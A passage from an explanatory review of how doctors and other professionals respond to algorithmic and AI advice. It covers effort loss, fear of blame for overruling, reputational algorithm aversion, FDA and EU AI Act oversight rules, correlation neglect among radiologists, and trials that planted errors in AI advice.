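| 40% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

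The 40% AI leaves the hospital worse off than no AI, whoever makes the final decision, but the loss is smaller if the doctor does. An AI that is right often enough should have the final say, because the doctor's lost effort then hardly matters. Athey and colleagues also show that a hospital might want what they call an "antagonistic AI", whose mistakes the doctor particularly dislikes, because she would work harder to avoid having to accept them.

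The loss can occur without a conflict of interest. If *α* and *β* are both 1, the hospital's payoff is 1 - *E* + *E*², which is lower with any imperfect AI than with none. However, Athey and colleagues find that a better AI is always worth having if people reduce their effort only slightly.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test whether people behave this way, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

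Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% AI. They were also more accurate, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that included recruiters' confidence, not for the interview decisions alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the share of correct interview decisions from Dell'Acqua's results.

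| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it. As Collins points out, their mistakes therefore came from overruling it too often, not from paying too little attention. Dell'Acqua reaches the opposite conclusion from a statistical analysis in which following the better AI more often appears to reduce accuracy. That analysis cannot isolate the effect of following the AI, because it relies on the random assignment of recruiters to one AI or the other, and that assignment also changed which recommendations they saw and how long they spent on each application.

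Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs and also described them in different words, for instance as performing "very well" or just "well", so either the percentages or the wording could have affected behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that people look less carefully when they have a better AI, but much weaker evidence that this makes their decisions worse. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always reveals the truth, but in the experiment, recruiters without an AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A hospital should therefore worry more about lost effort where an extra test would settle the matter than where a second look would add little.

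### Advice on what to look at

Some algorithms tell people which information to consider instead of recommending a decision. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from the tests an algorithm selects. She may give a test result too much or too little weight. If a test's correct weight is *a* and she uses *h*, her average squared error from that test is (*a* - *h*)² if she sees the result and *a*² if she does not. The algorithm should therefore show her a test only if *h* is closer to *a* than zero is.

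| | Correct weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but she overrates it so much that she does better without it. Her total error is 0.0925 if she sees tests 2 and 3, 0.14 if she sees none, and 0.2525 if she sees all three. Designers of weather apps face a similar choice. Many apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point better indicates how uncomfortable the air feels.

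If the algorithm always hides test 1, the doctor never learns to use it. Suppose she learns a test's correct weight after using it once. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. Showing her test 1 therefore gives a lower total error from the third patient onwards.

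Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm does best by always selecting the same set of tests. This set is more informative if the doctor learns faster or if the designer cares more about future patients. However, the first patients fare worse while she learns, and choosing the set requires knowing how she currently interprets each test.

An algorithm can also choose different facts to show for each patient. Guo and Spiess compare a naive user, who takes the facts shown at face value, with a sophisticated user, who also considers why the algorithm chose them. Suppose a patient's record contains a minor fact, which is 0 or 1, and a major fact, which is 0 or 9, with all combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of the two facts. It shows the minor fact when the sum of the two values is odd and the major fact when the sum is even.

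A sophisticated user can work out the missing fact from the software's choice and makes no error. Half of the time, a naive user sees only the minor fact and has to guess 4.5 for the major one. Her average squared error is 10.25. If the software always showed the major fact, the average squared error would be 0.25 for both kinds of user. The rule that eliminates the sophisticated user's error therefore gives the naive user 41 times the squared error she would have if the software always showed the major fact.

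Guo and Spiess recommend designing rules for naive users, because a sophisticated user does at least as well as a naive one with the same rule, and finding the best rule for sophisticated users can take an impractical amount of computation. If the facts are independent and each is a yes or no, the best rule for naive users is to highlight whatever is most surprising about the case.

When facts are related, showing one can mislead a naive user about another. Suppose two tests are never both positive, and the three remaining combinations are equally common. A patient is negative on both. If the software shows only that the first test was negative, a naive doctor raises her estimate that the second was positive from 1/3 to 1/2. Seeing neither result would have given her a more accurate picture of this patient.

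In a simulation by Guo and Spiess using data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area, a naive buyer formed a more accurate picture of a home from ten facts chosen by software than from all 43 available. But the software had access to the home's true features and value, and used them to choose the facts that would most improve the buyer's picture. Medical software doesn't have the diagnosis in advance, so it could not choose facts this well. The simulated buyer also considered every chosen fact and looked for no others, whereas a doctor might stop reading early or open the rest of the record.

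## Blame, reputation and rules that change the decision to follow

So far, the doctor has cared only about her patients and about saving effort. But she also has a career, which overruling an algorithm can damage or advance.

### A penalty for overruling

Let *k* be the extra cost to the doctor if she overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong. It might be a lawsuit, an audit or an awkward meeting with her head of department. If the algorithm recommends treatment and she withholds it from a patient who needs it, she loses *B* + *k* instead of *B*. Treating is then better for her when *p*(*B* + *k*) exceeds (1 - *p*)*H*, which means when

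*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* + *k*)

If benefit *B* and harm *H* both equal 1, the threshold is 1 / (2 + *k*). Raising *k* from 0 to 1 lowers it from 50% to 33%. If the algorithm advises against treatment, the feared error is a needless treatment, and the threshold rises to (*H* + *k*) / (*H* + *k* + *B*), which is 67% when *k* = 1.

Of the original 1,000 patients, 64 had a flag and a negative examination. They had a 37.5% chance of needing treatment, so the doctor was right to overrule the flag for all of them. Once *k* is above two-thirds, she treats them anyway, and the gain to patients drops from 96 to 80, the same as if she had never examined anybody.

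With a poorer algorithm, the penalty can make advice worse than none. Of the 400 patients flagged by the algorithm that picked out 160 in need and 240 others, only 40% needed treatment, so a doctor without fear of blame ignored it and treated nobody. If *k* is above one half, a doctor who fears blame treats all 400, and her patients are 80 worse off than they would be without the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by McLaughlin and Spiess, presents the model behind this calculation and proves that such cases exist even when the software uses the best possible recommendation rule.

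Even if no one else penalizes her, a doctor may judge each result against what would have happened if she had followed the advice, and feel losses more strongly than gains. If losses count twice as much as gains, this has the same effect on her choice as a penalty with *k* = *B*.

Outsiders probably punish decision-makers less for being too cautious than for not being cautious enough. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but seldom faces a malpractice suit. Similarly, nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. People are therefore most afraid to overrule a recommendation when it is the cautious one.

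Overriding the algorithm can burden the doctor even when she is right, for example if she must fill in a form for every override. If the burden of the form is *d*, her threshold for treating when the algorithm recommends treatment is (*H* - *d*) / (*H* + *B*). With benefit and harm of 1 and *d* = 0.5, this is 25%. If *d* is more than 1, she treats even a patient she knows does not need it, which a penalty for mistakes alone would never make her do.

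A doctor's fear of overruling an algorithm can sometimes help patients. If her own threshold was too high, a penalty that lowers it may correct her. But the penalty also leads her to ignore some of what she knows about the patient, most of all in hard cases, where she can't be sure of being right.

### Recommending less, and sometimes nothing

If doctors are afraid to overrule a recommendation to treat, the software should give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example that shows how much this can help. The doctor and the algorithm each have a finding about the patient, a number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. The two findings are unrelated, and the patient needs treatment if they add up to at least 100. The benefit of needed treatment equals the harm of unneeded treatment.

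Suppose the software prints "treat" when its finding is above 50 and "do not treat" otherwise. After "treat", a doctor who does not fear blame treats if her own finding is above 25. After "do not treat", she treats only if her finding is above 75. The table compares her with a doctor who is too afraid of blame to overrule "treat" but uses her own judgment after "do not treat".

| Share of correct decisions | No fear of blame | Never overrules "treat" |
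|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 75% | 75% |
| "Treat" above 50 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Best single cut-off | 87.5% (at 50) | 83.3% (at 67) |
| Best rule with silence in the middle | 91.7% (silent from 33 to 67) | 90% (silent from 40 to 80) |

Raising the cut-off to 67 recovers only a third of the loss caused by the doctor's fear. The software now advises against treatment for some patients whom it would treat if it were deciding alone, because the doctor will still use her own finding for them. Allowing the software to give no recommendation helps much more. Part of this improvement comes from having three messages instead of two, which also helps a doctor without fear. The frightened doctor gains more (6.7 points against 4.2) because she has no advice to overrule when the software is silent.

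The best recommendations to withhold are those based on middling scores, because these scores give the least information about which action is right, so little is lost. This can be worthwhile even for software that shows exact scores. A doctor may read any score above the treatment threshold as an instruction to treat, and hiding the scores closest to the threshold frees her to use her own evidence. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, hiding middling scores did almost no harm, although the participants faced no risk of a lawsuit.

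These remedies depend on knowing what doctors fear. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation should be made less often as the penalty for overruling it grows, but only for small penalties and under some technical conditions. They also assume that doctors face no blame for going against the algorithm's silence when it makes no recommendation. If a hospital's lawyers started to treat that silence as a warning, doctors would fear going against it too.

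### Overruling to look skilled

A doctor who always does what the software says may look replaceable. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that the fear of looking replaceable can alone make a rational person reject good advice.

Suppose half of a hospital's doctors are skilled and half are weak. They diagnose a disease that half of their patients have. On their own, skilled doctors are right 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, while the algorithm is right 80% of the time. Each doctor knows whether she is skilled, but her manager does not. He sees the algorithm's advice, her diagnosis and, later, whether the patient had the disease. She wants only to convince him that she is skilled.

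Patients do best if weak doctors follow the algorithm and skilled doctors follow their own judgment, which makes 85% of diagnoses correct. Weitzner proves that this cannot be an equilibrium. If only skilled doctors overruled the algorithm, overruling it would prove that a doctor was skilled, even if her diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Every weak doctor would then want to overrule it too.

If weak doctors overruled the algorithm whenever they disagreed with it, however, overruling it would not be a sign of skill, and they would look better by following it and being right more often. The temptations to overrule and to follow balance when weak doctors overrule the algorithm in about 55% of disagreements.

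| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors without the algorithm | 75% |
| Algorithm alone | 80% |
| Doctors with the algorithm, in equilibrium | 79.5% |
| Doctors with the algorithm, used efficiently | 85% |

The hospital would do slightly better using the algorithm without doctors, even though half the doctors are better than the algorithm. More of the algorithm's value is wasted in Weitzner's own example, where strong workers are right 62% of the time, weak workers 55% and the algorithm 60%. Weak workers follow the algorithm in only 1.5% of disagreements, so buying it improves the accuracy of the firm's forecasts by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

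A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse in two ways. Overruling it is less likely to lead to a visible mistake, and skilled doctors disagree with it more often, so weak doctors who overrule it are harder to tell apart from skilled ones.

Reputation and blame have opposite effects on a doctor's willingness to overrule an algorithm. Suppose she gains *r* when she overrules "treat" and is proved right, and loses *k* when she is proved wrong. With benefit and harm of 1, her threshold for treating becomes (1 + *r*) / (2 + *r* + *k*), which is 50% if *r* and *k* are equal. This is only a rough way to combine the models, since in Weitzner's the reward depends on how often other doctors overrule. But it suggests that a hospital could end up with too many overrides if it removed the penalty for mistaken ones and kept the admiration for correct ones.

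The obvious remedies have drawbacks. If the manager could not see the algorithm's advice, nobody could gain by defying it, but he would learn less about his staff and would be tempted to look. If doctors saw the advice only after committing to a diagnosis, they would report honestly, but accuracy would fall back to 75% in the example. A fixed long-term salary would remove the motive but might attract the weaker doctors. Observing results over time may do more than any of these remedies because, as Weitzner notes, a firm that sees frequent decisions soon learns from the results who is skilled. The theory therefore applies better to a specialist who makes a few memorable decisions than to a radiologist who reads thousands of scans, provided somebody checks the radiologist's readings against outcomes.

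### Experts who avoid the aid

Patients judge doctors too, usually with less evidence than a manager has. Economists call a service a credence good if the customer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) set up small online markets for such a service. In each, three participants played experts and three played clients with a large or a small problem. One expert's diagnoses were right 75% of the time, and the other two experts' were right 50% of the time. Clients could recognise each expert from round to round but never learned which one was more accurate.

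After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 coins a round to raise their accuracy to 90%, and they passed this cost on to clients. In some groups the payment improved the expert's own skill, and in others it rented an algorithmic aid that the expert could ignore. Clients saw which experts had paid.

The first experiment had 300 participants. Able and less able experts bought the skill improvement about equally often. Less able experts rented the aid more often from the start, and over all 15 remaining rounds they rented it 73% of the time, compared with 45% for able experts. The second experiment, with 312 new participants and a fee of 12 coins, compared a long game with one that ended after a single round with the aid.

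| Share renting the aid when first offered | Less able experts | Able experts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 84% | 56% |
| Second experiment, 15 rounds to come | 90% | 52% |
| Second experiment, one round only | 79% | 67% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. This fits the idea that able experts refuse the aid to show that they don't need it. Refusing works as a signal only if clients have time to notice the mistakes that less able experts soon make without the aid.

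The experts' beliefs support this explanation, but also make the behaviour look less sensible. In the long game, the able experts who expected clients to take renting as a sign of low ability all refused the aid when it first appeared, but they were a small group. About 80% of experts expected clients to think *better* of someone who rented, and 51% of clients said they did. Erlei and Meub asked these questions after the game, so the answers may partly reflect what had happened in it.

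Overruling harms clients in Weitzner's model, but refusing the aid did not harm them in the same way here. With honest treatment, a client of an able expert could expect to earn about 57 coins whether or not the expert rented the aid, because the fee cancelled out the benefit of better diagnosis. With the higher fee, refusing was better for the client. But if a hospital gave its doctors a cheap and accurate tool, patients would lose when an able doctor refused to use it. The participants were also not real experts. They clicked a button, and the researchers had assigned their accuracy, so the experiments show how people reason about such a signal but provide little evidence about professional pride.

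### What jurors hold against a doctor

In a malpractice case, courts generally judge a doctor's care against accepted medical practice. If she rejects advice that matches accepted practice and the patient suffers, both the advice and the standard count against her. If she follows unusual advice, she can't use accepted practice as a defence. The law therefore doesn't always favour following the software, but jurors may add a penalty of their own.

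Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some were told nothing about AI, and the others were given different information about what an AI had found. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed the problem too, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure.

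If real jurors behave like this, *k* is positive after an alarm and close to zero after an all-clear. Doctors would then have a legal reason to follow the algorithm's alarms but not its all-clears. This would lead to more follow-up tests and more treatment, but not to more agreement with software in general.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced the extra blame. This makes sense, because jurors otherwise hear only about a case where the alarm was correct. Among the original 1,000 patients, a third of the flags were false alarms, and a juror who knows this can see why a careful doctor might reject a flag. A hospital that records its software's false alarms could protect its doctors in court and make them less afraid to use their judgment.

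How a radiologist works with an AI also affects blame. In a later study of 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an AI flagged a brain scan but the radiologist missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

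The patient in the story fared no better with two readings, so jurors were rewarding visible diligence. A first reading without the AI can still be valuable, because the doctor forms an opinion before the flag can influence it. But it also takes time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may not want the extra reading.

The people in these studies reacted to short written cases without deliberating with other jurors or hearing expert witnesses, so their reactions are better evidence of the direction of *k* than of its size. A doctor who has read about such studies may still act on them, and her fear changes her threshold whether or not it is accurate.

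### Rules that require someone to review

Regulators worry mainly about clinicians who trust software too much. In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. One requires the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The US Food and Drug Administration gives its current interpretation of the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

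In FDA's public briefing on the revision, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials tied this condition to automation bias, which they defined as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. They said urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from facts such as weight and blood pressure can therefore avoid device regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not said which decisions count as time-critical.

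Software that analyses medical images is still a device however good its explanations are, so the exemption would not cover the AI in the jury studies.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation solves the earlier problem of double counting, because a doctor can see that the score already includes her examination result. But it does not remove the penalty for overruling. If she reviews the basis, correctly concludes that the patient has a 37.5% chance of needing treatment, and still faces *k* = 1, she treats. An observer would call this automation bias, but she has made no error of reasoning, and training her to be more sceptical would not change her choice.

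Another of the four conditions is that the software must support the clinician's judgment without directing it, so it can give a ranked list of options but not a single instruction. Under the revised guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. When only one option is appropriate, it does no harm if doctors are afraid to overrule the software. The risk is that the developer wrongly believes there is only one, because a lone recommendation is harder to overrule than the first item on a list.

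The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or reverse the output. This requirement was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

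A doctor gains little from a right to disregard the output if her employer or insurer punishes her for exercising it. Article 14 lowers the practical obstacles to an override, such as the burden *d* of a cumbersome form, more than it lowers *k*. Experiments can test whether awareness of the bias changes what clinicians do, and some have measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, physicians review an AI's prescriptions less closely as more patients are treated (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI, from the company Nolla Health, can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400,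 and then checks only a weekly sample.

The stages resemble a trial period for an adviser of unknown quality. If approving is the easy default and refusing needs a justification, a long run of approvals is weak evidence that the prescriptions were right. Even with perfect reviewers, seeing no harmful prescriptions in 100 patients would be compatible with a true rate of harmful prescriptions of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 500 patients with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for a drug that can kill.

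## How clinicians respond to algorithmic advice

Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of how well doctors use its advice, so many researchers apply a stricter standard. Under this standard, a person relies appropriately on an AI if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. But she doesn't know at the time whether the advice is right, so even the best policy available to her will lead her to accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice.

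Guo and colleagues point out that this standard can also lead to contradictory conclusions. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed its advice too rarely. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues look at cases where the AI disagrees with a person's first judgment, and compare her decisions with those a rational person would make with the same information.

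Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about whether to treat 100 patients. The X-ray is clear for 60 of them, and the algorithm is right about 48 of those. The X-ray is blurred for the other 40, and the algorithm is right about only 12. The doctor does best to follow the algorithm when the X-ray is clear and her own judgment when it is blurred, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct decisions. She still accepts 12 wrong recommendations and rejects 12 right ones.

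| Doctor's policy | Times she follows the algorithm | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 60 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it every time | 100 | 60 | 16 | 0 |
| Follows it for 90% of each kind | 90 | 58 | 12 | 6 |
| Follows it for 60% of each kind | 60 | 52 | 0 | 24 |

Reliance loss is the part of the shortfall that comes from following the algorithm too often or too rarely overall. It equals 76 minus the best result anyone could get while following the algorithm as often as this doctor does. Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the algorithm in the wrong cases.

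The doctor in the last row of the table follows the algorithm exactly as often as she should, but she gets the worst result. She needs to learn that the algorithm performs poorly on blurred images, and telling her to trust it more or less would not teach her that.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved performance, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too often. People did follow it more often than a rational person would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

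Guo and colleagues' method probably exaggerates discrimination loss when every case is different, because the rational person in their main calculation knows who turned out to be right on each question in the data, which no real person could know. They say that their conclusions also hold in a coarser calculation that avoids this problem. To use the method, a hospital would have to record what its doctors thought before they saw the advice, and few experiments with professionals have done this on a large scale.

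### 227 radiologists and an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues collected such data from 227 professional radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first version 2023, latest version August 2026). Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

The radiologists read chest X-rays of former Stanford patients, drawn from a set of 324. For each patient they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019 that used only the X-ray.

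Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. Most participants saw each patient once. Another 68 judged the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how it changed each person's opinion of a given X-ray. For 33 of them, the two readings were at least two weeks apart.

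The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With its help, the radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. When the AI put the probability of an abnormality below 20%, its advice made the radiologists more accurate. When it put the probability between about 20% and 60%, they made worse estimates and more wrong decisions than they did without it. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse with it.

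A rational doctor who understood the AI would not do worse on average with its help, whatever score it gave. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight the radiologists gave each source of evidence, using the same kind of exponents as in the fact-checking study. The exponent was 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 25%, and the AI independently supplies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. She should raise her estimate to 73%. With the measured exponents, she reaches only 40%. This is under-response, and it differs from the main error of the fact-checkers, who overrated their own evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more recent experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. ("DGP"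 stands for data-generating process.)

Under-response alone cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. A doctor who adjusts her reading towards the right answer but stops too soon still ends up closer to it than she started. Her reading gets worse only if she adjusts it too far or in the wrong direction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common among them as among other patients. A radiologist sees the shadow and raises her estimate from 20% to 50%. The software detects the same shadow and also shows 50%. Its score adds no new information, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four a second time and arrives at 80%.

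Correlation neglect can also lead her to change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the software shows 30% instead. That is above the base rate of 20%, so on its own it is evidence for pneumonia, and she raises her estimate above 50%. But the software's score is based on the same image she read, and it is lower than her own estimate. Among patients whose X-rays lead her to say 50%, those with a score as low as 30% may have pneumonia only 40% of the time, so she should have lowered her estimate.

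Agarwal and colleagues estimated what each radiologist should have concluded from the AI's score and their own assessment, and tested several explanations of how radiologists actually combined the two. The explanation that radiologists ignored the overlap between the two sources clearly fit best. The researchers also grouped the readings by comparing how the AI's score should have affected the radiologist with how it would affect someone who ignored the overlap.

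| The AI's score should have moved her estimate | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the same direction and at least as far | 25% | -9.5 points |
| In the same direction but less far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| In the opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

These changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares, which explains why the AI made no difference on average. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, so the data do not support the idea that fear of liability led them to raise their estimates after a worrying score but never lower them after a reassuring one.

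The analysis assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in the image that both she and the AI used. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The finding that middling scores made readings worse depends on neither point because it comes directly from the randomised comparison.

Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement would divide patients between them and the AI. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs, the researchers calculated that radiologists should handle about half the cases if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, usually without seeing the AI's score. If radiologists combined the score correctly with their own assessment, it would be best to show it to them much more often.

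The average also hides differences between the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. According to follow-up studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite, knowing one's own accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, while experience and unaided accuracy did not.

### When a weak AI does harm

Amin and colleagues analyze the effects of correlation neglect as AI improves. In their analysis, the benefit of advice is its marginal value to a perfect user minus a penalty for misuse. If decisions are scored by squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the doctor's decision and the best one. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

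Their doctor knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its evidence as new. Let *m*, *h* and *a* be the strength of the prior information, the doctor's evidence and the AI's evidence, and let *λ* be the information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. With *S* = *m* + *h* + *a*, her average squared error is

1/*S* + 2*λa*/*S*²

The first term would be her error if all the evidence really were independent. The second is the price of the overlap. Without the AI her error is 1/(*m* + *h*), and comparing the two shows that the AI helps her only if

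*a* > (*m* + *h*)(2*λ* - 1)

When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps the doctor. Above one half, a weak AI mostly duplicates what she already knows, and she is better off without the AI until it is strong enough. The table shows who makes the smallest errors when the prior information is as strong as the doctor's own evidence, with the AI's strength given as a multiple of the doctor's.

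| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With moderate overlap, a hospital should therefore first withhold the AI, then give it to the doctor, and finally let it decide alone. With high overlap, which in this example means above 75%, the hospital should go straight from withholding the AI to letting it decide alone.

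The harm from a weak AI is small, at least with these numbers. The most damaging AI raises the doctor's squared error by less than 1% when the overlap is 60%, and by about 6% when it is 80%. A hospital might reasonably accept this harm for a while if it expected the software to improve or the doctor to learn.

In the model, a doctor who learned to allow for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's would always add something, so the AI alone would never be best. The AI alone does best in the last column only because the doctor keeps double-counting the shared evidence, however good the AI becomes. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what doctors miss, which would reduce the overlap, and training doctors to recognise what the AI has already taken into account.

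The model leaves out the other error radiologists made in the experiment, which was giving the AI far too little weight. This error reduces the harm from double-counting but also wastes much of what a strong AI could contribute.

### Advice that is deliberately wrong

The AI in the radiology experiment made its own mistakes, but other researchers have planted mistakes to see whether doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

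Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
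|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points |

Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so a physician who spotted every planted error and relied on her own knowledge might also have scored below that group. The trial shows how much the quality of the advice mattered, but not how much worse physicians did than they would have done without advice.

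Results differ on whether wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate than they are with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were about as accurate with wrong advice as with none.

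In the second of these studies, physicians without any AI were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, presumably because those cases were hard for everybody. Researchers who compare doctors' accuracy after right and wrong advice may therefore blame the AI for errors the doctors would have made anyway. Inserting errors into the advice at random avoids this problem but creates another, because the errors can then fall on easy cases, where a real AI would seldom fail and doctors have good reason to believe it.

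*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the most dramatic figures, which come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. They were shown suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

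| Radiologist's experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results in the last column could reflect reasonable trust, because the researchers used the first ten mammograms to build up the system's credibility. Someone who initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely and then saw ten correct suggestions in a row should expect the next one to be right with a probability of 11/12, or 92%. Following such a system is sensible until the errors start to show. The experiment still gives good reason to worry about a product that performs well during a hospital's trial period and then deteriorates.

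It also makes sense for less experienced readers to follow advice more often, since they have less evidence of their own to set against it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an older experiment with chest X-rays that found the same pattern. Wrong advice misled both radiologists and other physicians, but it misled the other physicians more. Both groups were susceptible whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist, so at least part of what people call automation bias is a readiness to accept advice from anyone.

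The labelled source of advice may affect how people decide. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to look for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. Participants took longer to decide when the advice was attributed to an algorithm. A statistical model of their response times suggests that they wanted more evidence before deciding, not that they considered the algorithm less reliable.

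### Explanations make advice more persuasive

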